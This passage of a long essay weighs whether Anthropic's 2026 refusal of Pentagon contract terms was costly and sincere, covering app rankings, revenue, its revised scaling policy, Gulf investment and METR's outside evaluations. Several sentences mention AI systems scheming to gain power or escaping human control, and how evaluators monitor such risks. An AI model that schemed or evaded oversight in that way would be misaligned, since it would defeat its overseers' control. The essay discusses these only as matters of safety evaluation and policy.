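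The advertisements can't explain all of Claude's rise either. Claude had already climbed from 131st nine days before the game to 42nd before they came out. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* points to several product launches that had made Claude popular, particularly with businesses.

Accounts of the following two weeks conflict. Anthropic told EMARKETER that Claude had stayed in the top ten nearly every day since 8 February. Sensor Tower estimated that it was 22nd or lower on 22 February, and PhoneArena's *The top free U.S. App Store app gets to number one* says it spent much of the month in the 20s. Dataconomy reports that Claude was sixth on Wednesday 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. If Sensor Tower is right, the effect of the advertisements had levelled off, and Claude then rose at least 16 places in three days. The quarrel may therefore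 have begun to attract users before Anthropic refused anything.

Chart places are also a poor measure of downloads. An app near the top usually needs far more new users to gain one place than an app in the hundreds. Claude's downloads doubled as it climbed the last five places, passing the most popular apps in the country. So the refusal and the penalties probably explain a small share of the places Claude gained, but a much larger share of the people who joined in that final week.

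Even that final surge had several causes. Axios reports that people who urged others to leave ChatGPT also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a super PAC that supports Trump. Anthropic had recently made switching easier by letting new users import the information another chatbot had stored about them. US downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose 9 per cent, compared with a usual daily increase of 2 per cent.

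ChatGPT had already been losing ground for months before the refusal. Fortune (2026) reported three weeks beforehand that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen by more than 5 per cent in December. Digiday gives figures from Apptopia, a third data firm, on the seven largest chatbot apps in the United States. Between August 2025 and February 2026, ChatGPT's share fell from 57 to 42 per cent, while Gemini's rose from 13 to 25 per cent and Claude's from 1.5 to 4 per cent. Most of the share ChatGPT lost went to Gemini, whose maker, Google, had made no such refusal.

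### Trust, recruits and business customers

Digiday also reports scores from Pulsar, a firm that tracks sentiment in public conversation. The scores reflect people who were talking about Anthropic and OpenAI, not the public at large. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100 after the refusal, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. The gap grew by 8.9 points, 6.2 of which came from OpenAI's fall.

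Anthropic's advantage in reputation came mostly from OpenAI's decision to make a deal with the Pentagon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*. If OpenAI had waited a month or also refused, users angry at the Pentagon would have had less reason to leave ChatGPT for Claude.

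Some experts thought less of Anthropic. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the same reporters that Amodei "caused this mess" by exaggerating what the technology could do, before he warned the military not to rely on it.

The evidence on hiring is weak. Meyersohn and Gold report in *How Anthropic may benefit from its fight with Trump* that Anthropic kept 80 per cent of its employees and that 88 per cent of people offered technical jobs accepted. Its head of recruiting gave those figures the previous July, so they can't reflect the refusal. Meyersohn and Gold also mention Zoe Hitzig, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but she had left OpenAI over its advertising. Engineers and researchers at Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, which is better evidence of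 goodwill. One letter of support circulating at its competitors had about 850 signatures, according to Harbaugh, though signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs.

Digiday's data on business customers comes from Ramp, a financial technology company that can see what its clients buy. By March 2026, 56 per cent of the organisations on Ramp's system that paid for generative AI were paying Anthropic, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. Ramp also found that Anthropic won about 70 per cent of contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time. These figures are based on actual purchases and come from outside Anthropic, but nearly all of the year they cover was before the refusal. Digiday's headline nevertheless presents enterprise deals as one of the refusal's benefits.

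One company publicly connected its purchase to the dispute. Denver Riggleman, a former Republican congressman who runs a cybersecurity firm, told Harbaugh that he had been considering several AI suppliers and chose Anthropic because of its stand. However, more than 100 business customers made worried enquiries.

### Why revenue growth cannot settle it

Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in 2026 that any loss looks trivial beside it. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) gives Anthropic's run-rate revenue as $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. The Pentagon contract, at its ceiling, was worth about 0.15 per cent of that annual figure.

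Run-rate revenue had already risen by more than half between the end of December and February, so it would be a mistake to credit this growth to the refusal. Patience attributes the growth mainly to businesses and to Claude Code, a tool that writes software. Claude Code alone had a run-rate above $2.5 billion by February. Companies that employ programmers pay for it because it saves them work, and they had been buying it for months before the dispute.

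The people who downloaded Claude that weekend could have added only a little revenue. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that customers who pay by usage supplied 80 per cent of the $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of the year. Everything else, including every consumer subscription, came to about $3.3 billion. If the refusal had brought in a tenth of that, which seems generous, the gain would have been $330 million, or 2 per cent of the half-year's revenue. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that even inside large companies, people who use Claude for something other than coding bring in less than $75 a month each on average.

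The timing of the growth is less conclusive. Revenue rose fastest in April and May, well after the publicity had peaked, which fits a product spreading through workplaces. But EMARKETER points out that a company with hundreds of users takes a long time to change suppliers, so some firms that admired the refusal may have started paying only in the spring. The later slowdown is more informative. Revenue growth fell from more than 100 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, and Mowshowitz thinks the main reason was that customers disliked some of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's. Customers seem to have cared more about how well the models worked than about which company had stood up to the Pentagon.

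Critics of those who defend the refusal are wrong to take Anthropic's growth as proof that it lost nothing. The loss is the difference between what Anthropic earned and what it would have earned without the dispute. If it would have reached $70 billion a year without the dispute and reached $67 billion with it, the dispute cost $3 billion a year, and the accounts would not show it.

A shortage of computing power makes the losses and gains even harder to estimate. Anthropic told investors that it had at times wanted more capacity than cloud companies would supply. A company in that position can give a departing customer's capacity to someone else, so it loses less than the value of the cancelled contract. It also gains less from a sudden rush of new users, because it may have no spare capacity to serve them.

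The dispute did some lasting damage. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and promised never again to depend on one supplier. If it keeps that promise, Anthropic will not regain its old position, even with a ruling from the full D.C. Circuit overturning the designation. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the warning about lost revenue in Anthropic's prospectus, which does not include an estimate of the damage.

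The success of the November stock market listing does not prove that the dispute was harmless either. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the press expected it to seek a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion when it went public. If fear of the government lowered a value of $1.5 trillion by 1 per cent, shareholders lost $15 billion, or 75 times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract, and they gained as much if admiration for the refusal raised the value by 1 per cent. Neither effect could be distinguished from everything else that moves a share price.

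### What research on corporate stands predicts

*Corporate Sociopolitical Activism and Firm Value* (Bhagwat, Warren, Beck and colleagues, 2020) examined 293 occasions on which 149 companies publicly took a side on a partisan issue. On average, the companies' share prices did worse than the market would have led investors to expect. The researchers think investors saw activism as a sign that managers were spending effort on something risky and unrelated to profit. The reaction depended on how far the stand departed from the company's brand and from the values of the people the company relied on.

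That average is only a loose guide to Anthropic's case. The company had no public share price in February 2026, and it was arguing about the use of its own product rather than a social question outside its business. Its stand also suited its brand, since it had always sold itself as the cautious AI developer. But the stand offended a government that could punish it, and most companies in a sample of this kind faced no such threat.

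Hydock, Paharia and Blair (2020) studied how a company's size affects the result of taking a stand in *Should Your Brand Pick a Side?* They found in experiments that people are put off more by a stand they oppose than they are attracted by one they support. A brand with a large market share therefore tends to lose by taking sides, while a small brand can gain because it has few customers to offend and many people to win over.

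Suppose that Claude has 1,000 users and ChatGPT has 60,000, the ratio in Sensor Tower's estimate, and that half of each group approves of the refusal. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the Claude users who disapprove leave, and 2 per cent of the ChatGPT users who approve switch to Claude. Claude loses 50 users and gains 600. If ChatGPT had taken the same stand and users had responded at the same rates, it would have lost 3,000 and gained 10.

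This theory explains the app charts well, and it suggests that a refusal was a good bet in the consumer market but a bad one among business customers. More than half of the AI-buying organisations on Ramp's system already paid Anthropic, so it was a large supplier with much to lose. Patience estimates that businesses provide about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which means the larger part of its business was the part at risk.

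Meyersohn and Gold describe recent cases of companies that resisted Trump. Four law firms sued over executive orders restricting their work with the government, while many others made deals. The four have won in court so far, and the director of legal recruitment at WilmerHale, one of the four, said the firm had "a surge of candidates" from firms that settled. Meyersohn and Gold also compare Costco, which kept its diversity policies and whose sales and customer visits grew, with Target, which cut its policies back and whose sales and visits fell.

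The law firms are the closer match to Anthropic, since the government had threatened their business and they chose to fight. But the evidence for their gains includes no figures and comes mostly from lawyers with a reason to advertise them. Costco and Target differ in many ways besides their diversity policies. An article about companies that benefited from defiance also leaves out any that defied the president and suffered for it.

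### What could Anthropic have expected on 26 February?

Alison Taylor, a professor of business at New York University, called the refusal "a calculated political risk" in her interview with Meyersohn and Gold.

Anthropic had good evidence that a fight with the Pentagon was unlikely to put people off its app. Its advertisements had just won users by contrasting it with OpenAI. By 26 February it could also see that Claude had entered the top ten in the two days since the ultimatum. If its spokesperson was right about the sign-up records, its leaders had seen new highs all week while the quarrel was in the news. The law firms had already shown that a company could defy this administration, win early rulings and attract recruits.

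Other facts make the refusal look more like a gamble. The government had never designated an American company a supply chain risk, so Anthropic had no earlier case from which to estimate the damage. It could not know that OpenAI would sign its own deal within hours and draw so much of the public's anger, especially since Altman had spoken up for Anthropic's position. Very few large companies had openly opposed Trump since he returned to office. More would have done so if defiance were an obvious way to make money, though most had less to gain from a reputation for caution than Anthropic did.

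An insincere company would have needed roughly 800,000 to 2.3 million new subscribers, each paying $20 a month for a year, to cover its expected losses. In the earlier illustration, the government's threats had an expected cost of between $90 million and $450 million in 2026, and losing the contract would add as much as $100 million a year. The company would need more subscribers in practice, because serving them costs money. Anthropic might have hoped that a week of headlines would bring in 800,000 subscribers, but it could hardly have counted on 2.3 million.

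Anthropic's employees gave it a stronger material reason to refuse. Franzen reports that the company spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, or about $6.3 billion a year. If signing the Pentagon's clause had upset so many employees that Anthropic had to spend 5 per cent more to keep its staff, it would have cost the company $315 million a year. That is more than the low estimate of what refusing would cost, even without counting any new customers. Anthropic had reason to fear this. Nolan notes that the prospectus warns of departures and low morale if employees, many of whom joined for the safety mission, decide that the company isn't living up to it. Harbaugh reports that some employees of competing labs had threatened to leave unless their companies adopted Anthropic's limits.

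So an insincere company could have had good reasons to refuse, especially if it doubted Hegseth's threats. This makes the refusal weaker evidence of sincerity than the earlier likelihood ratio of 3 implied, but it is still some evidence. The same benefits would also have made a sincere company more willing to refuse. If they raise the probability of refusing from 0.6 to 0.75 for a sincere company and from 0.2 to 0.4 for an insincere one, the ratio is about 1.9. An observer who began at even odds would then put the chance of sincerity at about 65 per cent instead of 75.

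### The ledger

The table compares the gains and losses from the refusal. Anthropic's finance chief gave the courts the range for revenue at risk. He said the upper figure already accounted for how likely each customer was to read the ban in the broadest way, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

| Entry | Amount | How well known |
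|---|---|---|
| **Losses** | | |
| Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | The ceiling is known. How much of it Anthropic lost is not |
| Other revenue at risk in 2026 | Hundreds of millions to several billion dollars | Anthropic's estimate, from before the injunction |
| Sales that customers delayed or dropped | No total | Unknown |
| Legal costs | No total | Unknown |
| Effect of political risk on the share price | $15 billion for each per cent of a $1.5 trillion value | Unknown |
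| **Gains** | | |
| First place in Apple's US chart | No direct cash value | Known |
| Subscriptions bought in the app | Up 60 per cent in two days | Estimated by Lee, with no starting amount |
| Subscribers who joined because of the refusal and stayed | No total | Unknown |
| Business customers who chose Claude because of the refusal | One named firm | Total unknown |
| Easier hiring and fewer departures | $315 million a year if the refusal avoided a 5 per cent pay rise | An illustration. The real amount is unknown |
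| Growth in run-rate revenue, February to May | $33 billion a year | Known, but the refusal probably caused very little of it |

The refusal probably brought in enough subscription revenue to make up for the lost contract. Replacing $100 million a year would take about 420,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month, which is plausible given that Similarweb estimated Claude had 10 million daily users at the time. It is much less certain that the gain also covered the business Anthropic lost elsewhere. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many of the subscribers who joined in the week after the refusal were still paying six months later, and how much the customers who cancelled over the designation had been spending.

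## Which costs did Anthropic decline to bear?

The defenders list seven cases in which Anthropic gave up or risked money or favour. To judge how it behaves when its principles threaten either, we also need to look at cases in which it kept the money or favour.

### Why a list of sacrifices misleads

Suppose a principled company makes a sacrifice in 70 per cent of the conflicts between its principles and its interests, and an unprincipled one does so in 30 per cent. After ten conflicts each, the principled company can advertise about seven sacrifices and the unprincipled one about three. Three are enough for a flattering article, and readers who see only the sacrifices can't tell how many conflicts there were.

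On these figures, a sacrifice has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in the company's favour and a concession has a ratio of 3/7, so one concession cancels one sacrifice. Seven sacrifices alone would move even odds to about 377 to 1, and adding four concessions would lower them to about 13 to 1. Both results are far too extreme, because Anthropic's choices were not independent and some mattered much more than others, but they show how much leaving out cases can change the odds.

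Critics who list only broken promises make the same mistake in the other direction. It is fairer to choose the cases before looking at how they ended, for example by including every occasion when one of Anthropic's stated principles conflicted with revenue, investment, freedom of action or official goodwill. That list would include at least four concessions, but it would still be incomplete because outsiders rarely hear about deals that a company quietly accepted or turned down.

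### The pledge to pause

Anthropic promised in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this promise.

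The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that protection against model theft by the most capable states moved from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic also had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer has to make that case when a model reaches it. Anthropic kept every safeguard already in place.

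Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. One such safeguard was a level of security that the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

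The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, in October 2024, added a footnote that also let it loosen them if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that many people still took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. For more than a year, then, Anthropic had a reputation for being bound by its pledge even though it had kept a way out.

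Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the pledge was never much of a costly signal, and dropping it saved the company little. They came to prefer the revision to the alternatives, because a company that leaves in place a promise it doesn't intend to honour has a reason to understate the danger. Anthropic could have relied on the footnote instead, and it invited more criticism by dropping the pledge openly.

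One objection is especially awkward for Anthropic because it follows from the company's own reasoning. If no company can be careful alone without losing ground to competitors, Anthropic should have pressed harder for laws that bind everyone. It did ask for mandatory testing that June, but the draft bill that leaked in October was much weaker than Anthropic's argument required.

### SB 1047

Anthropic had an earlier chance to back a strong law with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

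In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that it would support the bill only if he amended it. It wanted him to remove a proposed new regulator and limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Companies would instead be liable if their carelessness led to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so the law should give companies a strong incentive to find out rather than prescribe specific practices.

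That argument is reasonable for most products but weaker for the disasters Anthropic warns about, since no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and in August Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Anthropic thus did not firmly endorse SB 1047, but it did not oppose the bill the way OpenAI, Google and Meta did. This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account. The bill's high threshold would have spared almost every startup, but Anthropic's main competitors would have faced real duties, so a company trying to burden them should have welcomed the bill. Anthropic instead asked for a weaker one. That request fits corrosive capture better, especially as Anthropic later backed bills that mainly required disclosure. The Decoder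 lists SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. But someone who thinks SB 1047 was badly drafted will see Anthropic's letters as prudent.

### Money from the Gulf

Amodei has long argued that authoritarian governments must not gain the lead in AI. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, but an Abu Dhabi fund bought a large part of the stake.

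In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was unhappy about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without some of that money. He wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the rule that no bad person should ever profit from Anthropic's success. He proposed to accept only financial stakes that gave the investors no control, and he still opposed building large AI data centres in the region.

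Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced in September 2025, two days before the company barred Chinese-owned customers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead the $30 billion round of February 2026.

Anthropic can defend the difference between the two decisions by arguing that a customer gets to use Claude and could copy its abilities, while a shareholder gets only a share of the profits. But Amodei himself saw a flaw in this defence, because investors who might fund the next round gain some influence even without a vote.

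How badly the decision reflects on Anthropic depends on what refusing the money would have cost. If Amodei was right that the company might have fallen behind without it, he gave up a principle under severe pressure. But if other investors would have bought the same shares for slightly less, he could have kept the principle at little cost. Suppose Gulf funds bought $1 billion of shares and others would have paid 5 per cent less. Refusing would then have cost Anthropic $50 million, a sixth of the $300 million a year it may have lost by turning away Chinese customers. Investors were eager in February 2026, so it is more plausible that Anthropic could have replaced the Gulf money at little cost in the later round than in the earlier one.

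### The looser terms for national security

Anthropic had been loosening its limits on military use for more than a year before the Pentagon dispute. In June 2024 it announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Anthropic said it would fit its restrictions to each agency's mission and legal powers, since a rule written for the public may not make sense for an intelligence service.

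By 2025 the ban on cyber operations no longer applied to defence users, and that autumn Anthropic offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions, keeping the two it later refused to give up. A critic can reasonably say that Anthropic kept most of its limits until an important customer objected.

The retreat also makes the final refusal stronger evidence that Anthropic has fixed limits, because a company without them would probably have conceded the last two points as well. But Anthropic bargained over all the other points, which counts against any broad claim that it resists military pressure.

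### Commitments that are harder to take back

Anthropic can rewrite its main safety policy whenever it likes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions between the original and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some may have been minor, but a policy that Anthropic can change this often does little to constrain it. The goals in the new safety roadmap are weaker still, since Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments and grades its own progress.

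An arrangement announced on 15 October 2026 gives outsiders some power. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can require redactions only within categories set in advance, though it decides what falls within them.

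春夏冬 (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms of METR's access, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly how much access it actually had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators get less information, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish.

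| Commitment | Who can change it | What discourages Anthropic from backing out |
|---|---|---|
| The old pledge to pause | Anthropic | Public criticism |
| Goals in the safety roadmap | Anthropic | Public criticism |
| METR's access and right to publish | Anthropic and METR, by contract | METR can tell the public what changed |
| Duties under SB 53 | California's legislature | Fines |

When Anthropic revises its policy, it chooses how to explain the change. METR can contradict Anthropic, and has. METR (2026) found in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, although METR agreed with the conclusion. In October, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But it thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards. METR wrote the October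 review under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto it, but Anthropic removed nothing.

The next report, in November, was a harder test because it touched on commercial secrets. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

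But readers could not check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, a much broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. METR began the work in August, before that announcement, so a later report will be a better test of the narrower terms.

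Anthropic says it withheld the evidence because publishing it could help other developers go faster. When a committee of the British Parliament asked to see the missing material, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. A company would want to keep such methods secret whether it was worried about an AI race or wanted to win it.

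A month before Anthropic published the terms of the arrangement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He pointed to METR's staff of about 35, its social ties to AI companies, the free model access it accepts from them, and grants that he traces to investors in Anthropic. He also argued that Anthropic can remove METR if it becomes inconvenient, which no bank can do to its regulator.

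METR's critical reviews are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The complaint about power still stands, because METR can publish a warning but cannot order Anthropic to stop. Access may also not be enough, even for a fully independent evaluator. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so evaluators have few precise safety claims to verify.

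The METR arrangement is therefore a better signal than the old pledge, because it exposes Anthropic to foreseeable embarrassment that it cannot fully control. The signal is still modest, because the arrangement also brought Anthropic credibility just before its stock market listing, and Anthropic had by then signed the White House accord, whose signatories promised to use outside auditors. However, Amodei had committed to embedded evaluators earlier in September, before the accord, so he was not merely complying with it.

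A law would bind Anthropic more tightly than any contract with METR. This is a problem for critics of the company's lobbying. If Anthropic only makes promises, they can say it may break them, and if it asks for a law to enforce them, they can call the request capture. They can resolve this by checking whether the law would bind Anthropic as firmly as its competitors.

### What the concessions count against

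All four concessions weaken the claim that Anthropic keeps its principles under pressure, but they are weaker evidence about regulatory capture. Taking money from Qatar changes no rule that applies to OpenAI or Google, and a company with no plan to capture regulators might have taken it for the same reason. The same is true of the looser terms for intelligence agencies. These two concessions are about as likely whether or not Anthropic has the deliberate plan that Sacks alleges.

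The change to the pause pledge is more relevant to that charge. Anthropic stopped promising certain safeguards by itself and began recommending them for everyone, as a company would if it wanted its rivals to share a burden. But a sincere company that feared losing a race would do the same. Anthropic's response to SB 1047 is also evidence against a plan to burden rivals, because the company asked for less regulation of its largest competitors when it could have had more.

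The record gives more support to the view that the warnings are marketing. A company that used safety to sell its products would make impressive promises while they were easy to keep and withdraw them as they became harder to keep, and Anthropic did roughly that with its pause pledge. But a marketing department would be unlikely to announce the withdrawal when a footnote already allowed the company to proceed.

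The concessions best support the charge of convenient belief. Amodei justified the Gulf money, and Anthropic justified the new safety policy, with versions of the argument that the company must stay at the frontier to do any good there. Someone can sincerely believe that and still use it to excuse nearly anything that helps the company grow. Anthropic did refuse the Pentagon's clause and turn away Chinese-owned customers, even though both decisions threatened its revenue. But it has not said in advance which concessions it would refuse even if refusing meant falling behind, so outsiders can learn its limits only when someone tests them.

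Those who think Anthropic's leaders mainly want political influence can explain the same concessions without accusing them of hypocrisy. A company needs money, advanced models and government customers to have a say in how the world handles AI, so its leaders might accept distasteful investors and looser terms to get it. Their response to SB 1047 fits this account less well, because leaders who mainly wanted to steer regulation would have had reason to fully support the strongest state bill of 2024, and they did not.

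## How do critics and defenders read the same record?

Critics and defenders of Anthropic agree on most of what the company did but disagree about its reasons and whether those reasons matter. They don't divide along party lines. Some of the harshest critics want more regulation than Anthropic does, and one writer who defended Anthropic in March 2026 was attacking the company's draft bill by October.

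### What the critics believe

Sacks has repeated his first accusation with few changes. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that Amodei had predicted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker had heard this from people he trusted, and Anthropic called it nonsense. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* Sacks called the supposed prediction hubristic and again accused Amodei of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Sacks also made an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He said a regulator for AI would work like the American offices that issue driving licences, with companies waiting for approval of their models while China went ahead.

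George Landrith, who runs the Frontiers of Freedom Institute, a conservative policy group, thinks the Pentagon dispute was mostly public relations. He had led a coalition letter urging Hegseth to cancel Anthropic's contract and treat its behaviour as a supply chain risk. In the Washington Examiner he argued that the company was demanding protections it already had, since mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and Pentagon policy disavows weapons that fire without human involvement. If he is right, Anthropic won a reputation for courage by defending limits that made no practical difference. But Landrith also wrote that Anthropic's constraints are incompatible with what soldiers may one day need, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the government has already ruled out what they forbid.

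A third reading comes from an Indian think tank, the Takshashila Institution. Its paper *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (March 2026) is about the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, which governments try to keep in few hands. AI companies used the comparison to argue that a few responsible developers should control the most powerful models, which would also have kept out new competitors. The think tank calls this an attempt at capture as much as a safety argument. The government then accepted that AI was too dangerous to leave unchecked, but not that companies should be in charge of it.

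This account explains how a company could have planned regulatory capture and still been penalized. The think tank has little evidence of a plan, however, because it infers the intention from how convenient the result was. It also expected Anthropic to settle and let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was still fighting in court in November, which is hard to explain if its limits were mainly for show.

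Other critics want strict regulation but object to Anthropic helping design it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* describes Amodei as a chief executive like any other, who wants to write his own rules.

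Karpf gives the fullest version of this criticism. He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but expects commercial ambition to distort his good intentions. He thinks every part of Amodei's plan for pacing AI benefits Anthropic, and that the company will revise any part that hinders it. He compares the outside evaluators working in Anthropic's offices to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. If evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, he expects the money to come from funders with a stake in Anthropic. Bank supervisors also work inside the firms they oversee, but they do so under legal authority.

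Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, is more skeptical of the warnings. He thinks chief executives talk about extinction and global treaties to distract people from safety measures that their companies could adopt immediately. He also cites the columnist Brian Merchant on "doom marketing", the suspected use of such warnings to advertise products.

### What the defenders believe

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, published *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, when Hegseth had only threatened penalties. He would have chosen a different issue, but was encouraged that Anthropic was willing to fight at all. He said the standoff made him more confident in Amodei's decisions on other subjects.

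His main example was research. Anthropic had recently said it was less than maximally worried about AI systems scheming to gain power. Alexander thought that either the company believed this or it wanted an excuse to drop expensive safety work. He reasoned that a company that would risk its income to prevent people from misusing AI was probably giving its honest opinion about scheming too.

Alexander wrote before the worst penalties and before Claude reached the top of the app charts, so he was judging the choice by its risks to Anthropic rather than its later benefits. His argument is weakest where it infers sincerity about research from sincerity about surveillance, since one need not imply the other.

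A few days after the penalties, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, denied that Anthropic had sought regulatory capture in any form. He argued that Anthropic had, to his great frustration, opposed or failed to support rules he wanted, and that its clashes with the White House had reduced the value of its future profits. He thought several other labs were lobbying mainly for their shareholders. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom he quotes, complained that opponents describe every attempt to regulate AI as capture, even a law as light as SB 53.

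Some defenders worry more about the example set for other companies. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued five days before Hegseth's ultimatum that punishing a supplier for its limits would teach the industry that "responsibility is a liability". The centre also reported that 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm whose partners include Donald Trump Jr., had declined to join an Anthropic funding round and cited the company's advocacy of regulation. An investor who expected that advocacy to shut out Anthropic's rivals should have found the shares more attractive. But 1789 may have disliked the company's politics, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in that round without it.

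In Anthropic's defence, Amodei says outsiders see only a small part of what the company does. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translates a December post in which he says he spent many hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047 in 2024, and that one investor made a "mafia-style" threat to get Anthropic to oppose it outright. He attributes some of the government's later hostility to the company's support for regulation. He admits that Anthropic has biases, but asks safety advocates not to dismiss its views as corporate interest, because it has learned from training and releasing models how a rule would work in practice.

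That experience is a good reason to listen to Anthropic. It is also one of the usual ways a regulated industry comes to guide its regulators, who often know less than the companies do.

### A strategy can still be worth having

Several commentators think Anthropic's refusal was good business and see nothing wrong with that. Alison Taylor called it a calculated political risk and told Meyersohn and Gold there was a decent chance that Anthropic would come out "looking better than anybody else". John Keker, a lawyer whose firm supported one of the law firms that sued the Trump administration, said more generally that "there are business benefits to having integrity".

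On 2 March, Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* called the resistance of several companies "strategic — not ideological". It argued that Anthropic's valuation depended on its brand as the safe alternative, and that its refusal had pleased the engineers it needed to recruit. These benefits don't rule out ideological motives, so the article's claim is stronger than its evidence supports.

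Unlike Landrith and some of Anthropic's admirers, Taylor doesn't assume that a stand must be either principled or profitable. A shopkeeper who gives correct change may be honest or may know that cheats lose customers, and the customers are better off either way. The motive matters when incentives change, because if Anthropic keeps its limits only to help its brand, it may drop them once customers stop caring.

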